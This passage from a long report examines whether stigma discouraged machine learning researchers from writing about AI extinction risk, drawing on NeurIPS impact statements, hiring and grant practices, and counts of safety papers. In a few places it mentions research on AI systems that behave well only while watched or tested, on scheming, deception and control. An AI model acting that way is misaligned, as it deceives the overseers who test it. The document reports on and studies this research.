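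Authors generally found benefits easier to write about than harms. Ashurst and colleagues found that synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They call this a crude measure. It probably understates the difference, because an author can describe a benefit, such as helping doctors, without using a synonym of "positive".

### What changed when authors could leave it out

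In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues similarly analyzed the 2021 conference. They searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 (32.9%). The year before, about 90% of authors had made at least some attempt at a discussion. The two figures are not quite comparable, because an author could discuss harm without using any of the search phrases. But Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the papers their search had not matched and found no discussion of social impact.

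They then read a random sample of 231 of the 768 statements. In 14%, authors wrote about malicious users, who might make deepfakes, spy on people or, in one case, develop biochemical weapons. In another 18%, authors warned about using the method outside its intended settings. Although NeurIPS had asked specifically about negative impacts, 36% of the statements covered positive ones, and a few covered nothing else. In 11%, authors proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in 2.2% they had put one into practice.

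Liu and colleagues noticed that authors often attributed the danger to bad data or bad people rather than to their own work. They recommended that authors also consider harm by well-intentioned users. The argument about extinction fits that category because it doesn't depend on anyone's bad intentions. Authors who think of harm as deliberate misuse of their algorithms will have trouble seeing this risk.

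The ethics reviews concentrated on similar subjects. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public reviews, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers asked about approval for experiments on people and animals, racial bias, dubious datasets, surveillance and energy use. They wanted authors to add something in 67% of reviews and to remove something in 6%. One reviewer asked for the removal of an experiment that predicted how attractive people are. These reviews therefore show little sign that reviewers discouraged authors from writing about harm. However, the ethics reviews of another 215 papers remain private because NeurIPS rejected the papers, and any dispute about a very alarming paper might well be among them.

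### How often did anyone mention catastrophe?

None of these three studies had a category for long-term, catastrophic or existential risk, so we can't use them to count the impact statements that mentioned such risks or to conclude that none did.

The subject may still have come up, even though the category is missing. The last word on the list of social terms that Ashurst and colleagues published is "safety", with 202 appearances, so "existential" could have appeared up to 202 times without making the list. The list alone therefore doesn't rule out that about one author in nine used the word, though that is very unlikely.

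The close reading by Nanayakkara and colleagues sets a tighter limit on how common mentions of extinction could have been, because readers who kept finding them would surely have made them a theme. Labour came up in 6% of the statements, or 18 out of 300. If 1% of all authors had mentioned extinction, the sample would have contained about three such statements, which are easy to leave out of a list of themes. If only five authors at the conference had mentioned it, a random sample of 300 would miss all five about 42% of the time. The subject was therefore almost certainly rare in 2020, but the close reading can't establish that nobody dared to raise it.

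The people who studied the requirement were familiar with existential risk from AI. The article by Prunkl and colleagues had six authors, five of whom had posts at the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Two of them were Carolyn Ashurst, who went on to lead the study of the 1,898 statements, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. Yet the article discusses the benefits and pitfalls of impact statements at length without mentioning extinction. Its authors may have thought extinction was irrelevant to an article about conference procedure, or that machine learning researchers would listen more readily if it was left out.

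The closest these studies come to a statement about advanced AI is in a 2021 paper on training agents. It mentions risks from a mismatch between what people want and what AI systems do, and suggests using data on human preferences to adjust and filter agents before deployment, "encouraging better alignment with human values". The passage that Liu and colleagues quote uses the vocabulary of alignment research but does not mention agents escaping control. The mention of biochemical weapons is also relevant because such weapons could cause a catastrophe, although there the danger comes from the people who would use them.

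A paper on self-distillation, a method of training a network on its own predictions, warned in a statement reproduced by Stanford HCI that machine errors "can lead to catastrophic consequences". The warning was about healthcare and self-driving cars, where a wrong prediction might kill a patient or a passenger. A search for the word "catastrophic" would wrongly count it as a mention of catastrophic risk.

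The other paper, about machines that learn better ways of training machines, says that as a fundamental technique "it seems to pose no substantial societal risk". The subject recalls I. J. Good's worry about self-improving machines. Disagreeing with him was sensible, since a slightly better optimizer is a very long way from his scenario. But a researcher who took his argument seriously might have been expected to mention it here, and a keyword search would not find it.

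### How to search the statements

Ashurst and colleagues have published all 1,898 statements, along with each paper's subject area and the type of institution its authors worked for. A few people could make a decent count of the statements that mention existential risk in perhaps a week. They could search for words such as "existential", "extinction", "catastrophic", "superintelligence", "general intelligence", "misalignment" and "humanity", then read every match. They would have to exclude "catastrophic forgetting" (when a network loses old skills as it learns new ones), the extinction of animal species, and many car crashes. Two people should independently sort the remaining matches, without seeing the authors' names, into ordinary accidents, very large disasters, and extinction or permanent loss of control.

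They should also read some statements that contain none of the words, since an author can describe losing control of a machine in plain English. If they read 300 at random and found no such descriptions, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unmatched statements, or some 19 papers, contained one. Stanford HCI's tool LLooM could help. It sorts texts by whether they meet a given criterion, such as discussing the risk of job losses from automation, and a researcher could add a criterion for loss of control.

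The count would be more informative for the 183 papers on reinforcement learning and planning than for the 125 on optimization, because building agents that pursue goals is more closely related to the argument that AI could cause extinction. It would be even better to find authors who had written openly about existential risk elsewhere by 2020, and compare that writing with their NeurIPS statements.

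### Why authors left it out

Many papers had no special connection to existential risk. Someone who proves that an algorithm needs fewer steps has no particular reason to discuss extinction, and the opt-out rates in theory and optimization fit this explanation well. But it can't be the whole explanation, because authors often wrote about harms that weren't specific to their papers. Liu and colleagues describe authors who explained that their method shared the privacy and fairness problems of its entire subfield. A paper on more capable agents could likewise mention the general problems of capable agents.

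From 2021 onwards, the instructions probably influenced what authors wrote, because the chairs' checklist named disinformation, surveillance and privacy, and busy people tend to write about the topics they are given. But authors had already concentrated on bias and privacy in 2020, before the chairs published the checklist, so it cannot have created the pattern. The 2020 call for papers asked about future consequences in general terms, though it mentioned unfair bias as a ground for rejecting a paper, which may have led some authors to discuss bias.

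Lack of expertise is a more likely explanation. Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a British research council asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list any possible environmental, health or societal impacts of their work. Very few considered the environment and none considered future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had felt "out of their depth". Nanoscience has a famous doomsday story about self-copying machines that consume the planet, but not knowing how to assess any distant consequence would be enough to explain the applicants' silence. Machine learning researchers had no more training in such assessments, and the NeurIPS rule gave them only a few months to prepare. As Critch and Krueger noted, they were also not in the habit of writing about harm.

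But they also had no training in privacy law or the sociology of discrimination, and they still wrote about privacy and discrimination. The likely difference is that by 2020 a newcomer could find a respectable sentence about bias in many other papers, while few contained one about extinction.

Many authors treated the statement as a formality. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on it, and just under half had spent less than one. Once the requirement was gone, two thirds of papers had no recognisable statement. This explains why the statements were short, but not what authors chose to put in them. A sentence about extinction takes no longer to write than one about bias, yet hardly anyone seems to have written one. This suggests that bias was the safer or more obvious choice, which again points to stigma.

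Fear of reviewers doesn't explain well, on its own, why authors kept quiet about existential risk in their 2020 statements. The statement took no space from the science and rarely affected the acceptance decision. The published statements also come from final versions, which authors prepared after NeurIPS had accepted their papers, so someone who feared only the reviewers could presumably have added a sentence then. Stigma might still have kept authors quiet if they feared what readers, future employers or co-authors would think.

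In 39% of the papers, at least one author worked for a company, and Prunkl and colleagues warned that companies have reasons to play down certain risks. Pressure from an employer differs from stigma, because a researcher who leaves out a danger to avoid objections from the legal department might have colleagues who would think no less of her for raising it.

The longest statement helps test several of these explanations. It ran to 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Some of the paper's 31 authors had worked mainly on analysing the model's social effects, and its last listed author was Dario Amodei, the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the statement discusses misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. This team had as much space as it wanted, took the task seriously and included people who knew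 the arguments about advanced AI very well. Box-ticking and lack of expertise therefore can't explain why the statement's main topics were all present or near-term harms. The authors may well have thought that GPT-3 was too weak to threaten anyone's control of anything, in which case they answered the question correctly. Or they may have thought that a passage about superintelligence would make the rest of the statement easier to dismiss.

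The statements are not enough to distinguish between those two possibilities, but they do rule out some simpler ones. Authors had enough space in 2020, the organisers did not restrict them to present harms, and most were willing to discuss social effects. Confidential surveys ask researchers what AI in general might do, whereas NeurIPS asked what one paper might do. So the difference between how rarely the statements mention extinction and how probable researchers say it is in surveys does not show that authors hid their beliefs. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can honestly believe that her own paper on image compression adds nothing to that risk.

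Authors would address existential risk more directly if the question named it. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire in 2022 that opens with "How is this work intended to reduce existential risks from advanced AI systems?" They also ask for a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. An author could not answer these questions by discussing only privacy. The first question is leading, because it invites authors to find a connection whether or not they had one in mind, but a conference could use a more neutral version in an experiment. It could ask some authors, chosen at random, about broader impacts in the 2020 wording, and ask the others the same question with an added phrase about much more capable future systems. It could also promise half of each group that their answers would stay confidential. If the added phrase made authors much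 more likely to mention extinction, then in 2020 they had mostly been following instructions. If authors mentioned extinction much more often when promised confidentiality, that would be good evidence of stigma.

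## Do hiring, tenure and grants punish talk of extinction?

NeurIPS hardly ever rejected a paper over its impact statement, but the statement stayed in print under its authors' names, and a hiring committee could read it years later. The people who admit doctoral students, write references, appoint professors and award grants and tenure know whose work they are judging. A researcher who talks about extinction could be penalized at any of these steps, even if conferences accept all her papers.

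### Applying for a doctorate

In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (2020), Adam Gleave, a Berkeley doctoral student who had helped with admissions, explained how American doctoral programmes choose students. Graduate students in AI usually screen the applications first and pass a shortlist to professors. One of his colleagues had read 120 applications in a year, spending about eight minutes on each, though each was 20 or 30 pages long. Publications and letters of reference mostly decide the outcome, but a very bad personal statement can ruin a good application.

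A reader with eight minutes has no time to find out whether a sentence about human extinction has a good argument behind it. Gleave advised applicants to spend only two or three sentences on the social importance of their work, stick to technical topics and leave out moral philosophy. Gleave also advised them to imagine both Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell reading the statement, and to cite sources that appeal to both camps, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Some students were therefore learning the milder vocabulary before starting their doctorates.

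Some of this advice isn't about stigma. Gleave also warned that applicants who call their own topic a priority may insult a reader who works on something else, which would apply equally to an applicant who wanted to cure cancer. He published his own application. Berkeley, Washington, Oxford and Cambridge admitted him and Carnegie Mellon didn't, but he said he couldn't tell whether he got in because of the application or in spite of it.

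In late 2022 a prospective applicant to Stanford asked an online forum, *Is interest in alignment worth mentioning for grad school applications?* One person advised mentioning it only to groups that already worked on it. Another person, who was trying to work out how to mention "my real motivations" in a thesis proposal, thought talk of existential risk would put off most potential supervisors. But someone else had cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a personal statement and still got into "some pretty respectable programs".

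One commenter guessed, with low confidence, that applicants to machine learning programmes who are interested in alignment tend to be worse at machine learning than other applicants. A professor who believed this might mark such an applicant down even with no objection to alignment research. A strong publication record should remove this kind of penalty.

Most of this is guesswork about what professors think, from people who already cared about alignment. The advice could persist even if it is wrong, because if applicants follow it, professors rarely see an application that mentions extinction and nobody finds out how they would react.

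### From letters of reference to tenure

Applicants normally don't see their letters of reference, so a supervisor who finds a student's views embarrassing can say so in the letter or write a less warm one. A letter can also hurt a student even if nobody involved objects to her views. Gleave warned that projects at AI Safety Camp, a volunteer programme that forms teams around a mentor's idea, could be harder to publish, and that the mentors were often not in a good position to write recommendations. A student who spent her summer there might have a weaker application than one who spent it in an ordinary laboratory.

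Professors hiring a colleague may work beside that person for thirty years, so they have reason to care about more than the candidate's papers. David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard who was about to become a professor at Boston University, compared the attitude to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Such suspicion would particularly handicap a professor, whose job includes recruiting students.

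Saphra also said safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that universities had plenty of students for it. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years. A department with many such students has a practical reason to hire someone who can supervise them. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn wrote in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* that academics seemed more and more open to arguments about the risks of advanced AI.

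Krueger's career shows that open concern about extinction did not rule out an appointment. He co-wrote ARCHES in 2020, was running a laboratory at Cambridge by late 2022, and now has a post in Montreal. His case doesn't show how many others applied and failed. Counting the university jobs advertised in "AI safety" wouldn't answer the question either, because a department can fill such a post with someone who studies chatbot errors and has never mentioned extinction. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists research institutes that welcome newcomers, but many of the openings it describes are fellowships and visits, which are much less secure than a professorship.

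According to Physics Today's *When tenure fails*, many academics say that leaving before the tenure decision is more common than being refused, so a count of refusals would miss most of the people who fail. Over ten years, the physics department at Pennsylvania State University gave tenure to nine people and refused nobody, but it "gently" urged two assistant professors to move on. If both left, the department lost two of eleven candidates, or 18%. In the same way, a machine learning department could lose people who talk about extinction, and its records would not show why.

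The evidence leaves out people who left quietly, failed to get in or never spoke up. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Dan Hendrycks founded after his doctorate, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction. The organisation wrote in the preface that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. It had an interest in saying so, and the list of signatories can't show who agreed but was afraid to sign.

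Even when a researcher is known to have left academia, the reason is hard to determine. Hendrycks, Gleave and Hobbhahn all went on to run non-profits that work on AI safety, and each could have chosen that work without being driven out. Pay and computing power are other possible reasons to leave. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and academics can't afford the computers that train the largest models. Moving to a company doesn't guarantee freedom to speak, either. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

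### How to test hiring

None of these people cites a controlled test of hiring, and there may never have been one. The easiest place to start would be the emails that prospective doctoral students send to professors. Experimenters could email professors as an invented student, keeping her grades, research experience and proposed project the same and changing only the sentence about her motive. In one version she would want to make medical software reliable, and in another to prevent AI from causing human extinction. As in the reviewing experiment proposed earlier, a third version should give an equally grand motive that carries no stigma, such as ending hunger.

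Suppose 30% of professors who get the medical version offer to talk. At the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters would need about 290 professors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%, and about 1,250 for each version to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 25%.

They should also give half of the invented students a strong research record and the other half a weak one. If mentioning extinction reduced replies only to the weak students, professors were probably treating the subject as a sign of low ability. If it reduced replies to the strong students just as much, stigma would be a better explanation.

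Fake applicants waste professors' time, so an ethics board would have to decide whether the findings justified wasting that time. The method would also fail for faculty jobs, since a search committee would soon discover that the candidate did not exist. Experimenters could instead ask professors to score applications they know are fictional, varying several details to make the study's purpose less obvious. But professors who know they are in a study may be fairer than they would be in a real search.

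### Money and standing from outside the university

A researcher who worries about extinction can also gain from saying so. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reported that the foundation had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with what it calls "transformative AI", including universities and individual researchers. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 open letter, pays for doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships and keeps a public list of academics interested in the subject. *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute*, a thank-you post, says that people used to rely on obscure spreadsheets, which left it unclear whether the academics on them wanted to be known for this work.

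In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues describe this community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They say its members build it up in four ways: through online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and follows safety research on web forums in her spare time. She could become well known in the community without ever needing a professor to approve her ideas.

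Ahmed told the philosophy podcast Overthink, in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that one of the main things people seemed to want was a community where they could discuss these ideas "without being stigmatized". Her remark is useful evidence of stigma because, as a critic of the community, she has little reason to exaggerate its hardships. But it doesn't show who stigmatized them, and many of the people she had in mind were not academics.

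A good reputation in this community can hurt a researcher's reputation elsewhere. To join the AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, people must first earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and a professional job in alignment is not enough. Krueger has written that some claims common on LessWrong lead established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but feel sure of themselves. The posts that earn a young researcher a fellowship might therefore count against her in a faculty interview.

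Critics of AI safety think financial pressure now mainly encourages talk of extinction. Ahmed said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that belief that artificial general intelligence is coming attracts far more funding than work on everyday harms. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argues that money and political influence have shifted attention from people AI already harms to existential risks. If they are right, a researcher who studies discrimination may feel pressed to present that work as AI safety, the reverse of the rewording by Hendrycks and others.

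But some funding is open to people who don't believe AI threatens extinction. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $225,000 to six essays in a contest for new arguments that might change its own views on AI, according to a summary of the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. An essay arguing that the risk was small could qualify as well as one arguing that it was large. The Center for AI Safety ran a prize for detecting hidden behaviour in neural networks, which contestants could win without sharing the Center's motive or holding any view about extinction. The Center's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses "Quality-Adjusted Research Years" to measure the benefits of that prize, a NeurIPS social event and a workshop.

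Much of the grant money is also meant mainly for technical work. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gives OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute as examples. A computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A social scientist who fears extinction might therefore find it harder to get funding than an engineer who has never thought about it.

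Technology companies funded academic computer scientists long before the recent growth in safety grants. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) examined computer science professors at MIT, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley and found that 125 of the 148 whose funding sources were known (84%) had received money from large technology firms at some point, including as students or employees. Those 125 were 47% of all the professors examined. It is unclear what the companies would want these professors to say about extinction, since a warning can make a product sound powerful but can also invite regulation.

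### A public grant programme with philanthropic partners

Public grant panels differ from the foundations because their reviewers need not share the funder's concerns. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a programme officer usually consults three to ten outside experts. These experts know who is applying and judge the applicants' qualifications as well as the project's scientific merit and benefits to society. Applicants later receive the full reviews without the reviewers' names. Researchers who mentioned extinction in their proposals could pool their reviews to see what the experts objected to, which job candidates can rarely do.

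In 2023 NSF joined two foundations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, in a programme with a planned $20 million in awards over two years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and listed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

The introduction and programme description of NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, do not mention extinction or losing control of AI. They discuss healthcare, criminal justice, finance and autonomous vehicles, and ask for systems that can withstand "tail risks" (rare but severe outcomes) and "unknown unknowns". Someone who knew the arguments about extinction would still have recognised parts of the call. Among the failures to prevent, NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", as the game-playing agent did when it kept skilfully collecting keys it didn't need. NSF also invited methods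 for inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary tests would miss, which could help catch a system that behaves well only while its makers are watching.

A researcher worried about car crashes and one worried about extinction could both have used these words in an application. But NSF would have turned down a proposal that rested on argument alone, because applicants had to explain how they would validate their methods through simulation, prototypes and work with real learning systems. NSF returned proposals for the larger grants, of $800,001 to $1.5 million, without review if they had no plan to experiment on an actual system. Hanna, the invented researcher from earlier, could have proposed to study small agents that pursue the wrong goal, but not to write a long argument about machines that do not exist yet.

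NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards and spoke of "user safety". ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported 11 projects, including work on reinforcement learning and on algorithms that take safety into account. An award notice from the same partnership, reproduced by GrantEngine, describes tests on F1Tenth, a set of small self-driving vehicles. Open Philanthropy gave money to the programme because of the risks of advanced AI, and the programme paid for experiments with miniature cars. These experiments may be a sensible way to study control in unfamiliar conditions, but the notice doesn't show whether the award winners had ever worried about larger risks.

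Ahmed mentioned this $20 million to Overthink as an example of how the AI safety community passes its money through "more traditional institutions". The foundations helped set the programme's aims, which NSF described as joint goals. They had less say over who won, because NSF ran the reviews and made the decisions. The foundations could only observe and read anonymised reviews, and their employees could not take part in any proposal.

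The programme's last deadline was in January 2024, and Transformer reported in 2025 that federal agencies had only limited interest in alignment research. An American academic who wants public money therefore still has reason to describe her work as reliability research, while one who applies to a foundation may do better to name the danger. The same professor could apply to both for one project, and such pairs of applications would be strong evidence of rewording because only the funder would differ.

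### How departures can change an average

Suppose that 20 of 100 academics put the chance of extinction from AI at 30% and the other 80 put it at 3%. The average is (20 × 30% + 80 × 3%) / 100, or 8.4%. If half of the more worried group leave for companies and non-profits, the average among the remaining 90 falls to (10 × 30% + 80 × 3%) / 90, or 6.0%, while the median stays at 3%.

Anyone who compared the two averages might conclude that academics had become less worried, although nobody had changed their mind. The average falls by the same amount whether the ten left because colleagues shunned them or because a company offered them five times the money. Departures change the average only when the groups lose different shares of their members. If half of each group had left, the average would still be 8.4%.

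Fellowships can instead raise the average. If 20 newcomers who say 30% joined the original 100 academics, the average would rise to 12%, and the median would again be 3%. If ten worried academics left and ten equally worried newcomers arrived, the average would stay at 8.4%, and a survey would show no sign that stigma had driven anyone out or that money had drawn anyone in.

The median shows none of these changes, because it moves only when the worried group approaches half of the total. Also reporting the share of people whose estimate is at least 10% would help. That share starts at 20% and falls to 11% if ten worried academics leave, or rises to 33% if 20 worried newcomers join instead. But it would also fall if ten people stayed in their jobs and changed their minds. To tell departures from changes of mind, a survey team would have to keep in touch with people after they left their universities,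 when their academic email addresses tend to stop working.

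## How often do machine learning papers deal with catastrophic risk?

Counts of papers at conferences such as NeurIPS can include researchers who have left their universities and are hard to survey. At the three main conferences, safety research grew from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. No one appears to have counted how many of those papers mention human extinction, and that number could have followed a quite different trend.

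### What a count can measure

The simplest method is to count a phrase, such as "existential risk". A computer can do this in minutes, but it will miss papers that describe the danger in other words. Counting topics requires human readers or a language model to sort each paper using a list of categories. Citations show whose work authors rely on, or at least want to acknowledge. Co-authorship shows who works with whom, and Roytburg and Miller used it to measure the distance between safety and ethics researchers.

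Counting papers by topic can't separate a change in research from a change in how authors describe it, because the sorting depends on the authors' wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers who worry about extinction write 100 accepted papers in 2019 and another 100 in 2026. In 2019, 20 of the abstracts mention dangerous future systems and the other 80 discuss reliability. In 2026, 60 mention dangerous future systems. Anyone sorting by abstract would report that research on dangerous AI had tripled, even if the experiments were of the same kind in both years. If authors had become more guarded instead, the same method would show a decline even though the research hadn't changed.

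### Safety papers at the three main conferences

In 2026 a team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes: AI safety (misalignment and the dangers of the most advanced models), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general work on capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

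| Year | Papers on safety | All accepted papers | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (before NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share almost tripled between 2023 and 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and papers take many months to write and get through review, so work by researchers who had turned to chatbots should have started to appear in bulk around 2024. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction may also have made the subject more respectable, but annual totals can't separate the two effects.

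The language model also gave each safety paper one of 17 subtopics. From 2020 to 2022 the largest was adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs designed to fool a model. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, overtook it in 2023 and is the largest over the whole period, with 657 papers. Alignment training is second with 457, followed by adversarial robustness with 298 and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) with 286. By 2023 researchers had much more interesting networks to look inside, and part of the shift may be a change of label, since people who attack chatbots tend to call it red-teaming. The shift is therefore weak evidence that worried researchers had worked on robustness only until they could speak freely.

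The subtopics closest to the argument for extinction contain few papers. The model assigned 34 papers to scheming and deception, nine to control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm) and five to "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Together these make up about 2% of the safety papers and fewer than one in a thousand of all accepted papers. The true numbers are probably higher, because each paper got only one subtopic, and a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity might count as interpretability. Much of this research appears only in preprints, workshops and blog posts, which the team did not cover.

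The main difficulty with the table is that a paper's class can depend on the motive given in its abstract. If Hanna, the invented researcher who worries about extinction, writes her abstract about hospital scanners, the language model should file her paper under reliability. If she describes the same experiments as a defence against an AI that deceives its makers, the model should file it under safety. Some of the rise from nine papers to 999 may therefore come from authors who became more open about work they were already doing. The team has published its instructions to the model, so anyone could easily check this by submitting a few hundred abstracts twice, once as written and once with a different motive. If many changed class, the table would partly measure how authors word their abstracts.

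The team wanted to score how relevant each paper was to existential risk, but didn't because they found that language models judge this badly and that even human judgements can contradict one another. Someone else asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro whether each of ten papers linked to MATS, the training programme for newcomers to alignment, aimed to reduce existential risk. It answered yes for all ten. For a paper that tests language models' knowledge of their own situation, its explanation was that such knowledge could help an advanced model behave well only during tests. It didn't cite any passage where the researchers had written about existential risk. All ten answers could be right, given the programme the papers came from, but a language model that can supply this motive for any paper is not a reliable way to find out which researchers had it.

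### Who writes the safety papers?

The team also searched the full text of the safety papers for affiliations with, or acknowledgements of, a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 (56%) had such a tie, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the team could retrieve (16%).

A percentage based on nine papers means little, but the rest of the data also show a decline. Over the whole period, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a tie. Excluding 2026, the figure was around 450 of 1,350, or a third, so the share in 2026 was about half the earlier average. The team thinks it missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

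Papers with a tie to an organisation on the list rose from five to 150, while papers without one rose from four to 804, so outsiders wrote about 85% of the additional papers. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy is credited in the most papers (120), followed by the Long-Term Future Fund (ten). A tie is also weak evidence of worry about extinction, because the list includes companies. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the papers and OpenAI's on 74, and some of them may simply want products that work as intended.

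These figures are some evidence against the suspicion that safety research depends on philanthropic money, since most of the recent authors seem to manage without it. They are less informative about stigma. The subject may have become respectable enough for people with no connection to the old community to choose it, or "safety" may now cover a lot of work that was never disreputable, such as stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb. A student who works on that may never have thought about extinction, but her paper would still count as a safety paper without a tie.

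### Was safety research always broader than extinction?

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that safety research has always been broad. They worry that if people equate the field with existential risk, researchers with other motives will feel excluded and sceptics will resist useful safety measures.

In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, Web of Science and Scopus. They looked for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term connected with a stage in a system's life, such as training or deployment. The search found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, then screened the full set and kept 383.

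The most common risk, in 110 of the papers, was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. Another 72 dealt with a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a network reaches its decisions, and 57 with weak control over what systems do, including goals that don't match people's preferences. The smallest group, 20 papers on undesirable behaviour, contains the few that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as directly about existential risk. If they missed none in the other groups, at most about 5% of the collection was directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety belongs to the same tradition as safety work in aviation and nuclear power, but that existential risk still deserves study.

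One objection is that a literature full of reworded papers would look the same. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose "stated motivation" did not include a clear need for safe AI. That is a sensible rule for a literature review, but authors who reword a paper change its stated motivation. Hanna's paper on scanners would have counted as evidence that safety researchers care about ordinary reliability.

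The two highly cited papers they chose to represent research on noise and outliers show the problem. One is about detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the other is about testing image classifiers with corrupted pictures. Dan Hendrycks, who later wrote openly about existential risk, was the lead author of both. His later writing doesn't establish what he was thinking at the time, but it isn't safe to assume he had only everyday reliability in mind.

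Still, the objection has limits. If any paper on robustness could be motivated by a hidden fear of extinction, no paper could count as evidence against the theory. A hidden motive is also implausible for most of this literature, because engineers have ordinary reasons to want things like a stable power grid. The terms on Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's map of titles and abstracts include smart grids, ships, food safety and support vector machines, a method that was popular before deep learning.

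Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are right that many people have tried to make AI reliable without thinking about extinction. Their review is much weaker evidence about the smaller group who called their field "AI safety" in 2015, because a search for "robust" selects papers by topic, not by whether the researchers belonged to that group. It would help to check how many of the people who wrote the 383 papers have written openly about existential risk elsewhere. If 2% had, the possibility that researchers reworded their motives would hardly affect the argument, but if 40% had, the range of motives stated in the papers would be much weaker evidence of why the work was done.

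In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) expanded the collection to 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from AI companies and safety organisations, and compared them with 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences. "Catastrophic" was among the words that distinguished the safety papers. They connect it with catastrophic risks, but some uses may refer to catastrophic forgetting, a common topic in continual learning, which was also a distinctive term. When they sorted the papers by hand, they assigned 21 to the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and 20 to coups and political destabilisation, compared with 154 to robots and other physical systems.

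They also converted each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Over the years, the safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. This could mean that safety researchers were adopting the language of present harms, or that researchers on both sides had started to write about the same chatbots. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI writing tools may also have made the two groups' prose more alike. They acknowledge that their methods can't fully capture what authors intend.

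An earlier count shows how much the results depend on where researchers draw the line between ethics and technical safety. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found strong growth after 2015, led by research on interpretability and explanation. They included "existential risk" in their search for AI ethics, with "machine ethics" and "friendly AI", but not in their searches for technical safety. A mathematical paper on existential risk from AI would therefore have counted as ethics. Their search for value alignment also required the word "ethics", so it missed any technical paper that didn't use it. They don't seem to have been hostile to the subject, since they considered value alignment the most important topic in the long run. But their graphs of technical safety don't show whether anyone was writing about extinction.

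### Where the phrase "existential risk" appears

For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts. They found 3,437 documents on all kinds of danger. The number published each year grew from around ten in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

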